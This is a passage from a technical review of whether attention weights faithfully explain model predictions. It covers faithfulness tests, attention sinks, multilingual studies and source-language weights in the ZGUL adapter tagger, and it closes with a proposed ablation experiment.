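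These results partly support both sides. A model trained normally learns attention weights that are informative about the task, but another model can make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the adversarially trained models should worry anyone who wants a faithful one. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers can deliberately train a model to have misleading attention.

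### Words that count against a prediction

Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so a weight doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classifies the review as negative. The two phrases influence the output in opposite directions, but attention can only mark both as important.

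Their faithfulness violation test takes the input with the largest score, removes it and computes

ΔC = confidence before removal − confidence after removal

A violation occurs when ΔC and the score have opposite signs. For attention, this means any case in which the model becomes more confident without its most heavily weighted input. The table gives the percentage of violations. The first and last rows repeat the figures reported above. For the other two rows, Liu and colleagues used only the sign of the gradient in one and only its size in the other.

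| Score | Yelp reviews | News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

They emphasise the missing sign, but attention fails partly because it often picks out the wrong word. The scores in the third row are never negative either, yet produced far fewer violations than the plain weights. A better choice of word therefore helps even when the direction of its influence is unknown.

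Other common tests of faithfulness did not detect these violations. One of them, sufficiency, measures how much the prediction changes when only the highest-scoring words are kept, and its results were almost the same for explanations with and without violations. Violations also became more frequent when the researchers added layers to their models, which is a concern for today's models with dozens of layers. However, the test for violations examines only the highest score for each text, and removing an input can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

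### Attention in current language models

The classifiers of 2019 had one or two attention layers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a transformer with 32 layers of 36 heads each, which has 1,152 sets of attention weights for every word piece it produces. Averaging them gives a single explanation, but a few word pieces can dominate the average.

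These word pieces are called attention sinks, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes them as a small set of tokens with disproportionately large weights. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), they are often special markers or tokens at the beginning of the text, and need not be important to its meaning. A common explanation, also given above for adapters, is that the attention weights must add up to 1, so the model puts any surplus where it does little harm. The separator marker that Kobayashi and colleagues studied in BERT is an early case. Some engineers now add gates, which can reduce a head's output directly and make the sink less necessary.

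Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect in NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages. They had it translate 1,000 English sentences into four African languages and recorded its cross-attention over the English text. The table gives the percentage of attention weight on each kind of English word piece.

| Translation into | Ordinary words | Punctuation | Language tags | Special markers, mainly the end of the sentence |
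|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 78.1 |
| Kikuyu | 9.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 86.6 |
| Somali | 13.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 82.3 |
| Luo | 9.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 85.7 |

With German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi as target languages, ordinary words still received only 17% to 20% of the attention. This is a concern for the Attention Transport Distance between languages, which is calculated from the cross-attention of a similar translation model, M2M-100. If M2M-100 also puts much of its attention on the end marker, and the calculation includes that marker, then part of the distance between two languages reflects how much attention the marker gets in each.

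Mutisya and Mugane recommend setting the weights of markers, tags and punctuation to zero and rescaling the rest. They report that clear patterns for language families then emerge, but their figures don't support this. The entropy of the remaining weights, which measures how widely they are spread, is 6.50 for Swahili, 6.56 for Luo, 6.80 for Kikuyu and 6.89 for Somali. Only Swahili and Kikuyu are related, but Swahili's entropy is closer to Luo's. On the other two measures, Swahili is also closer to an unrelated language than to Kikuyu. Mutisya and Mugane checked the corrected weights partly by looking for sensible matches between words, which tests plausibility.

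Another approach is to learn which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, want to know which parts of a document influenced a language model's answer. They define influence by removal: a part is influential if the answer becomes much less probable without it. Their score for one part is

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + …

where a₁ is the attention that the first head gives to that part while the model writes the answer, and θ₁ is a coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, they remove random parts of many training documents, measure how the probability of the answer changes, and fit the coefficients to predict these changes. After that, they can score new documents without removing anything.

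In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head of the model concentrated on the three distances mentioned in the match report, while two others concentrated on apparently unrelated words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that their scores are several times faster to compute than those from methods that need many removals for each new document, and about as reliable, even for models where plain averages of attention are quite inaccurate. Attention weights evidently contain information about influence, but extracting it requires experiments on the particular model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images.

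Removal tests are now routine for large language models, whatever the explanation method. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports deletion and sufficiency tests on six models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses removal tests to compare five ways of scoring the input of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, each with and without an added graph of influences. The graph improved the result in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average.

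*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also tightens the definition of faithfulness by setting two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a given set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included such interventions. For example, replacing words with a mask is a valid test only if the model saw masked text in training. Otherwise its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing word was important. By this standard, many earlier removal experiments are hard to interpret.

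### Tests in several languages

Nearly all of these experiments used English text, but Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, covered English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, with three tasks in each. They compared mBERT and XLM-R with monolingual BERT and RoBERTa models. For attention, they used the last layer's weights at the token that represents the whole text.

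One of their main measures is sufficiency. Another is comprehensiveness, the drop in the probability of the predicted class after removal of the highest-scoring word pieces. They repeat this for different proportions of the text, usually 10%, 20% and 50%, and divide the average by the result for randomly chosen pieces, so a score of 1 means no better than random. Averaging their results for attention over the three tasks gives these comprehensiveness scores:

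| Language | mBERT | BERT, one language | XLM-R | RoBERTa, one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.82 | 1.70 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Chinese | 1.40 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Spanish | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| French | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.57 |
| Hindi | 1.17 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Attention in mBERT, the model inside ZGUL, looks reasonably faithful here on average, but its scores differ sharply between tasks. It scored between 1.26 and 3.21 in the six tasks that classify a single text by topic or sentiment. In the nine tasks that involve two texts, such as natural language inference or recognising paraphrases, it scored between 0.98 and 1.05, about the same as random. In XLM-R, attention scored 2.01 on English news topics and between 0.90 and 1.24 on the other 14 tasks.

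Other methods were not clearly better. On the French tasks with XLM-R, attention had the highest comprehensiveness of the five methods, but its score was only 1.09. Multiplying attention by its gradient barely changed the score (also 1.09), although it had made a great difference in the violation test. Comprehensiveness counts a rise in confidence as zero, so it cannot fully reflect the cases that concerned Liu and colleagues.

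Zhao and Aletras conclude that explanations become less faithful as multilingual models get larger, but for attention the evidence is mixed. When they replaced XLM-R with a version about twice the size, the gap between the multilingual and single-language models grew from 0.07 to 0.20 in sufficiency but shrank from 0.26 to 0.21 in comprehensiveness. mBERT is also larger than the single-language BERT models, yet attention scored higher in mBERT for four of the five languages.

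Their other explanation, that multilingual models split words into more pieces, is better supported. They report a correlation of −0.91 between the extra splitting and the difference in comprehensiveness, but it rests on six comparisons, from three languages and two kinds of model. The stronger evidence is that the comprehensiveness of attention in the French tasks rose from 1.09 to 1.39 when they gave XLM-R the tokenizer and vocabulary of the French RoBERTa. They also tried softer versions of both measures, which partly obscure every word piece according to its score instead of removing some entirely. On these, multilingual and single-language models hardly differed.

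Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared explanations across translations instead of removing words. They relied on Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs, and both are natural text. Zaman and Belinkov scored the words of English sentences and of their translations, matched the words automatically, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. If "8pm" corresponded to "20 Uhr" in German, they added the scores of the two German words before the comparison.

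The eight methods tested on natural language inference with mBERT and XLM-R did not include attention weights. With Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations, a gradient-based method reached the highest correlation, 0.72, while some others were close to zero. The same methods differed little in sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.41 for these four languages, but only 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai, which the models also handled less accurately.

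However, consistency between translations is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that always highlighted nouns would be consistent whatever the model did. One of the best consistency scores, 0.70, went to a method that measures how active a layer is at each word, which gives each word the same score whichever output one wants to explain. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because if a model processes Thai differently from English, faithful explanations for the two languages should differ.

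### From words to source languages

The translation test would make no sense for source weights, because translating a sentence from Assamese into Bhojpuri ought to change which sources a tagger uses. The removal tests transfer much better. Serrano and Smith could not try every combination of words to find the smallest set whose removal changes a prediction, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words. If a tagger has four sources, there are only 14 ways to remove some but not all of them, so an experimenter can try every one.

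Having few sources also makes comparisons between two rankings less reliable. A film review of 179 words gives 15,931 pairs of words to compare, while four sources give only six pairs. Results for a single word piece therefore mean little, and one has to combine results from many sentences and preferably many target languages.

Each source language has its own module, so removing a module leaves the sentence intact. The removal may still fail the second condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, because the tagger was trained with all its modules. It is probably a milder change than deleting a word, since softmax can bring a source language's weight close to zero during normal use. Experimenters could check this by examining the range of weights in training.

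Each source-language weight multiplies an adapter's output directly, and the adapter's label describes its contents more reliably than a word describes its vector. An LSTM's vector for "waste" contains much of the surrounding review, whereas a Bengali adapter's parameters come from training on Bengali text. The adapter's input, however, is still a mixture in all but the first layer. In the 2019 classifiers, everything the final layer received had passed through the weighted sum, but in an adapter model, the frozen model's output bypasses the weights. Changing the source weights might therefore have little effect even if the adapters' corrections differ considerably.

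The first two tests of Wiegreffe and Pinter need little adaptation. One can train the tagger with equal weights to see whether it needs the learned ones, and train it several times to see whether the same sources get the most weight each time. Their adversary would be especially informative, because if a second tagger could make the same predictions while giving most of its weight to distant languages, a high correlation between weight and relatedness would be weak evidence of how the first tagger works. The violation test also applies, because a source's weight is always positive, even when the source makes the correct tag less likely.

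Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method could also improve the correlation test. Rathore and colleagues averaged ZGUL's source weights over all layers, which treats every layer as equally important. ZGUL has 12 layers with two attention networks in each, so the method would need 24 coefficients, which experimenters could fit by removing adapters at random and measuring how the predictions change.

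## Experiments that alter the weights over source languages

The ZGUL paper already contains a small experiment in which only the source weights change. Rathore and colleagues took the baseline tagger from their correlation test, which has ZGUL's sources and adapters but no attention networks, and ran it on the target languages with three settings of the source weights. One puts all the weight on the most related source, and another gives every source the same weight. The last starts from equal weights and adjusts them by entropy minimisation. These are the average F1 scores:

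| Weights at test time | Germanic | Slavic | African | Indo-Aryan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the most related source | 50.3 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Equal | 46.8 | 54.4 | 48.7 | 59.5 |
| Entropy-minimised | 50.3 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 61.1 |

The entropy-minimised weights barely correlate with relatedness, yet they match or beat the most related adapter in three of the four groups. They also outperform equal weights for all 15 target languages. Good weights therefore don't have to follow relatedness, at least in this tagger. If anything, the comparison favours the most related adapter, because the task adapter was trained on the output of one language adapter at a time, never a mixture.

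The weights matter much more in some groups than in others. The best and worst settings are 3.5 points apart in the Germanic group but only 0.8 points apart in the Slavic group, where the score for Upper Sorbian stays between 74.6 and 75.0 in every setting. ZGUL's weights correlate most strongly with relatedness in the Slavic group. If ZGUL is as insensitive to the weights as the baseline tagger, they have little influence on its accuracy there. They could still affect individual tags, since new errors and new corrections can cancel out in an average.

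Rathore and colleagues swapped adapters in a tagger whose task adapter was trained only on English sentences. Replacing the English adapter with the most related one raised the Indo-Aryan average from 38.9 to 44.7 but changed the other three averages by less than a point. They did not try putting all the weight on the least related source, which would show whether the most related adapter does well because of its language.

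Adding training sentences in the other source languages had a much larger effect, raising the Indo-Aryan average from 44.7 to 61.8 with the most related adapter in place at test time. The tagger evidently stores much of what it learns from Hindi, Bengali and Urdu in the task adapter. The source weights cannot reflect this influence, because every sentence passes through the whole task adapter regardless of the weights.

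Results from mBERT fine-tuned on all the source languages, without language adapters, support the same conclusion. This model has no source weights, but it scored 52.0, 55.4, 53.7 and 66.1 in the four groups, better than every setting in the table. ZGUL scored only 0.8 to 3.2 points higher, although it trains far fewer parameters (41 million against 177 million).

### How entropy minimisation changes the weights

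Wang and colleagues measure the tagger's uncertainty about a sentence by its entropy:

H = −(sum of P(c | w) · log P(c | w) over all words w and tags c)

Here P(c | w) is the probability that the tagger gives to tag c for word w. H is zero if the tagger is certain about every word, and largest if it considers all tags equally likely. Each step then changes every weight αᵢ a little in the direction that lowers H:

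αᵢ ← αᵢ − γ · ∂H/∂αᵢ

The derivative ∂H/∂αᵢ is the rate at which H rises as αᵢ increases, and γ sets the step size. Rathore and colleagues apply the step to the scores that go into softmax, so the weights still add up to 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a word is either a name or not. The tagger's score for "name" is 3 with the Bengali adapter alone and −1 with the Hindi adapter alone, and a score s gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With equal weights the score is 1, so the probability is 0.73 and H is 0.58. One step with γ = 1 changes the weights to 0.60 for Bengali and 0.40 for Hindi, which raises the probability to 0.80 and lowers H to 0.50.

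The method would do the same if the word were not a name, because it does not use the correct tag. It gives more weight to whichever adapter strengthens the tagger's current top answer, even if that answer is wrong. Rathore and colleagues suggest that such confident mistakes explain why the method slightly lowered ZGUL's scores for Kinyarwanda and Luganda. The procedure does not take relatedness into account, so the low correlations are not surprising.

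Wang and colleagues also compared these weights with learned attention. They trained AdapterFusion on English sentences to combine the same kind of language adapters for named-entity recognition. Its average score was 61.8, about two points below equal weights and nearly five below ten steps of entropy minimisation. The English-only training data provided little information about when the other adapters were useful. AdapterFusion also trains a value matrix, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

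Getting the better scores slowed their system down. It processed 200 sentences per second with equal weights, 62 with one step and 9 with ten.

### Removing parts of ZGUL

Rathore and colleagues also tested ZGUL with each of its components removed in turn. They presumably retrained it after removing an attention network, because the next linear layer takes input from both attention networks.

| Version | Germanic | Slavic | African | Indo-Aryan |
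|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ZGUL | 54.0 | 56.2 | 54.6 | 69.3 |
| Without LANG2VEC | 52.0 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 62.9 |
| Without FUSION | 52.7 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 64.5 |
| Without entropy minimisation | 51.6 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.6 |

Removing LANG2VEC lowers the tagger's performance more than removing FUSION in all four groups, and LANG2VEC's weights correlate more strongly with relatedness. These results do not establish that the tagger benefits from weights that follow relatedness, because each ablation removes a whole network, including its weights for every source. The ablations cannot show whether Bengali's weight predicts the effect of the Bengali adapter, or whether LANG2VEC would have been as useful with different weights.

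The largest loss, for Assamese, also did not recur with a different model. With mBERT, removing LANG2VEC lowered the Assamese score from 74.4 to 61.5 and raised the Bhojpuri score by 0.1. When Rathore and colleagues repeated the ablation with XLM-R, Assamese rose by 0.4 and Bhojpuri fell by 6.2. The test sets for these two languages have only about 100 sentences each.

The last row of the table is better evidence about the weights, because leaving out entropy minimisation changes only the source weights at test time and none of ZGUL's trained parameters. Entropy minimisation raised the score from 58.0 to 64.1 for Bhojpuri and from 14.9 to 20.2 for Gothic, but only from 76.0 to 76.8 for Upper Sorbian. ZGUL's predictions therefore depend on its source weights, at least for some languages.

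Rathore and colleagues computed their correlations with the adjusted weights and reported none for the weights before adjustment. Comparing the two would be informative because, if the adjustment improved accuracy without raising the correlation, the improvement would have come from something other than relatedness.

The XLM-R experiment also comes close to removing a single source. No Bengali adapter was available for XLM-R, so Rathore and colleagues also left out the Bengali training sentences. ZGUL scored 59.3 on Assamese, 15 points lower than with mBERT and Bengali, and slightly higher on Bhojpuri. The model without language adapters also scored 10 points lower on Assamese, so most of ZGUL's drop probably comes from the missing training sentences or the change of pretrained model, although the pattern is also consistent with ZGUL relying on Bengali for Assamese, as its weights suggest.

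### Removing and swapping language adapters

If a language adapter hardly affects the output, its weight cannot matter much either. Kunz and Holmström (2024), in *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, tested how much such adapters contribute, using one at a time. They trained task adapters on top of a source language's adapter for three tasks: recognising paraphrases, natural language inference, and choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. At test time they switched to the target language's adapter, kept the source's, or used none. They also trained models that never had a language adapter. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

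| Language adapter at test time | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| The target's | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| The source's | 70.2 | 64.8 |
| None, removed after training | 71.0 | 59.8 |
| None, and none in training | 72.6 | 64.9 |

XLM-R did slightly better with no adapter than with the source language's adapter. mBERT lost 5 points when its adapter was removed at test time, but a version trained and tested without one did as well as any other. The loss therefore shows that the model had learned to rely on the adapter, not that the adapter supplied knowledge the model needed. Kunz and Holmström conclude that language adapters do not play an interpretable role in these tasks.

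Some individual effects are much larger than the averages. In natural language inference with English as the source, mBERT got 62.7% right in Arabic with the English adapter but only 38.7% with the Arabic one, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The Arabic adapter was the worst choice, even though no source can be more closely related to Arabic than Arabic itself. In XLM-R, the Arabic adapter was better than the English one by 2.8 points. An adapter's usefulness evidently depends on the particular adapter and the model it is used in, as well as on its language.

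Schlenker and colleagues compared Llama models with and without language adapters on question answering and topic classification. The adapters helped consistently only in question answering with Llama 2 for Afrikaans, Galician and Icelandic, which were not in its pretraining data. That benefit disappeared with Llama 3.1, which was pretrained on about seven times as much text. Relatedness between source and target had little effect. English was the best source for question answering whatever the target, while German and Spanish were better for topic classification.

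ZGUL's targets are also unseen languages, but many of its adapters are for languages that mBERT has seen, such as English, German, Hindi and Russian. If those adapters make only small corrections, the weights on them have little effect on the output. But the evidence from Kunz and Holmström and from Schlenker and colleagues comes from tasks that require understanding whole sentences or passages, and adapters may matter more for tagging individual words.

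There is some evidence that small weights indicate small contributions. In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) used AdapterFusion to combine adapters for eight English tasks, rather than for different languages. They recorded how strongly AdapterFusion activated each adapter on average, then removed the least active ones from every layer of the trained model. With two adapters left per layer, the model performed about as well as with all eight.

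This result is consistent with faithful weights, but the experiment lacks a control. Rücklé and colleagues did not report what happens when the most active adapters are removed first, or when adapters are removed at random. If any two adapters would have been enough, the result is only weak evidence that the weights are faithful. The eight adapters include the one for the task itself, which was probably kept and may account for most of the remaining performance.

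### Similar attention, different results

Another way to change the weights is to change how a model learns them. Esmaeili, Seddik and colleagues (2025) did this for programming languages in *Analysis of AdvFusion*. When they used AdapterFusion to combine adapters for six languages, the model gave over 80% of its attention on Ruby code to the Ruby adapter in most layers. Their method, AdvFusion, first sets the target language's adapter to zero so that the model has to learn to attend to the others, then restores the adapter and continues training.

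This changed the attention considerably. In one small model, CodeBERT, the Go adapter now received 53% of the attention in the second layer, and the Python adapter received 56% in the fourth. The model's English summaries of Ruby code improved from 15.4 to 16.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written summaries on a scale of 0 to 100. The new attention pattern may not have caused the gain, since AdvFusion also retrains the value matrices and adds a training phase.

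In a later experiment, Esmaeili and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder translate programs into Julia. They combined adapters for Julia, Ruby, Scala and Swift, using either standard adapters or a more compact type called Compacter. The last column gives the percentage of problems the model solved at the first attempt.

| Method | Where the attention goes | Solved |
|---|---|---|
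| AdapterFusion, standard | Fairly even, slightly more to Julia in the middle layers | 32.9 |
| AdvFusion, standard | Even in the lower layers, mostly Julia in the upper ones | 31.6 |
| AdapterFusion, Compacter | Julia in the early and middle layers, then Ruby and Scala | 24.3 |
| AdvFusion, Compacter | Even in the early and middle layers, then Ruby and Scala | 36.0 |

The two versions with standard adapters distribute their attention differently but solve almost the same share of problems. The two with Compacter both shift their attention to Ruby and Scala in the upper layers, but their scores differ by nearly 12 points. Esmaeili and colleagues suggest that attention to Ruby helps with Julia because the two languages have similar syntax, but they acknowledge that attention alone does not determine performance.

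The attention patterns come from only 18 translation samples, and the two Compacter versions differ in the earlier layers. The results also do not show that the weights are unfaithful within any one model. Each model has its own value matrices, so the same weight on Ruby can have a different effect in each. Finding out what a weight means in a particular model requires intervening in that model.

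### A direct test

For ZGUL, such a test could work as follows:

1. Run the trained tagger on the test sentences of one target language, and record its source weights and the probabilities it gives to each tag.
2. Disable one source in every layer by replacing its adapter's output with the residual, which is what the adapter would return if it made no correction. Keep all the source weights at their recorded values.
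3. Run the tagger again and measure how much the tag probabilities change, averaged over all words.
4. Restore the adapter and repeat the procedure for each of the other sources.
5. Rank the sources by the size of the change, and compare this ranking first with the weights and then with relatedness.

The first comparison tests faithfulness. The second shows whether the tagger relies on related languages, regardless of its attention weights. Neither comparison needs correct tags, but with them an experimenter could also measure the change in F1, which would show whether each source language helps or harms tagging.

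The weights have to stay fixed in step 2. FUSION computes its keys from the adapters' outputs, so disabling Bengali would otherwise change the weights too, and entropy minimisation could then compensate for part of the damage. A second run in which the weights can adapt would show how easily the other sources replace the missing one. Disabling sources in pairs would also be useful, because disabling Hindi or Urdu alone may change little if both supply the same information.

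The way of disabling a source can affect the ranking. Serrano and Smith removed words by setting their weights to zero and scaling up the others. Doing the same for a source with weight w and value v changes a layer's output by w(m − v), where m is the weighted average of the remaining values. The table applies both methods to the invented tagger whose closest relative has a high weight but makes almost no correction:

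| Source | Weight | Correction | Change if its correction is disabled | Change if its weight goes to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest relative | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.03 | +0.57 |
| More distant relative | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Unrelated language | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The closest relative has the smallest effect without rescaling and the largest with it. Its adapter contributes almost nothing, but its high weight keeps the other two weights low, and rescaling raises them. Turning off the rescaling measures what the tagger gets from the closest relative's adapter, which is what people usually want to know when they read a source weight. An experimenter should report both results, because a large difference between them would show that a weight acts mainly by suppressing the other sources.

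Each of ZGUL's 15 targets has only three or four sources, so even if the weights were unrelated to the effects, the source with the highest weight would have the largest effect for four or five targets. Eight or more such matches would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the targets were independent, but they are not, because targets in the same group share a tagger.

A fixed preference for certain sources could also produce many matches. One could check for this by running the tagger on Assamese with its average weights for Bhojpuri, and vice versa. If the predictions hardly change, the differences between the two sets of weights matter little, even if they follow relatedness.

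None of the teams whose source weights appear above reports running this test. Rücklé and colleagues used the closest method, but with tasks instead of languages. Hou and colleagues compared Russian and Italian as sources for Ukrainian, but trained a separate model for each combination. The router-steering experiments do intervene in trained models, but they act on experts that do not belong to particular source languages.

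The test would require little computation. ZGUL's test sets contain about 12,000 sentences, and running each one once normally and once with each source disabled would take about 52,000 runs. At the 200 sentences per second that Wang and colleagues measured for a mixture of adapters, that is less than five minutes. ZGUL would be somewhat slower because it has two attention networks per layer.
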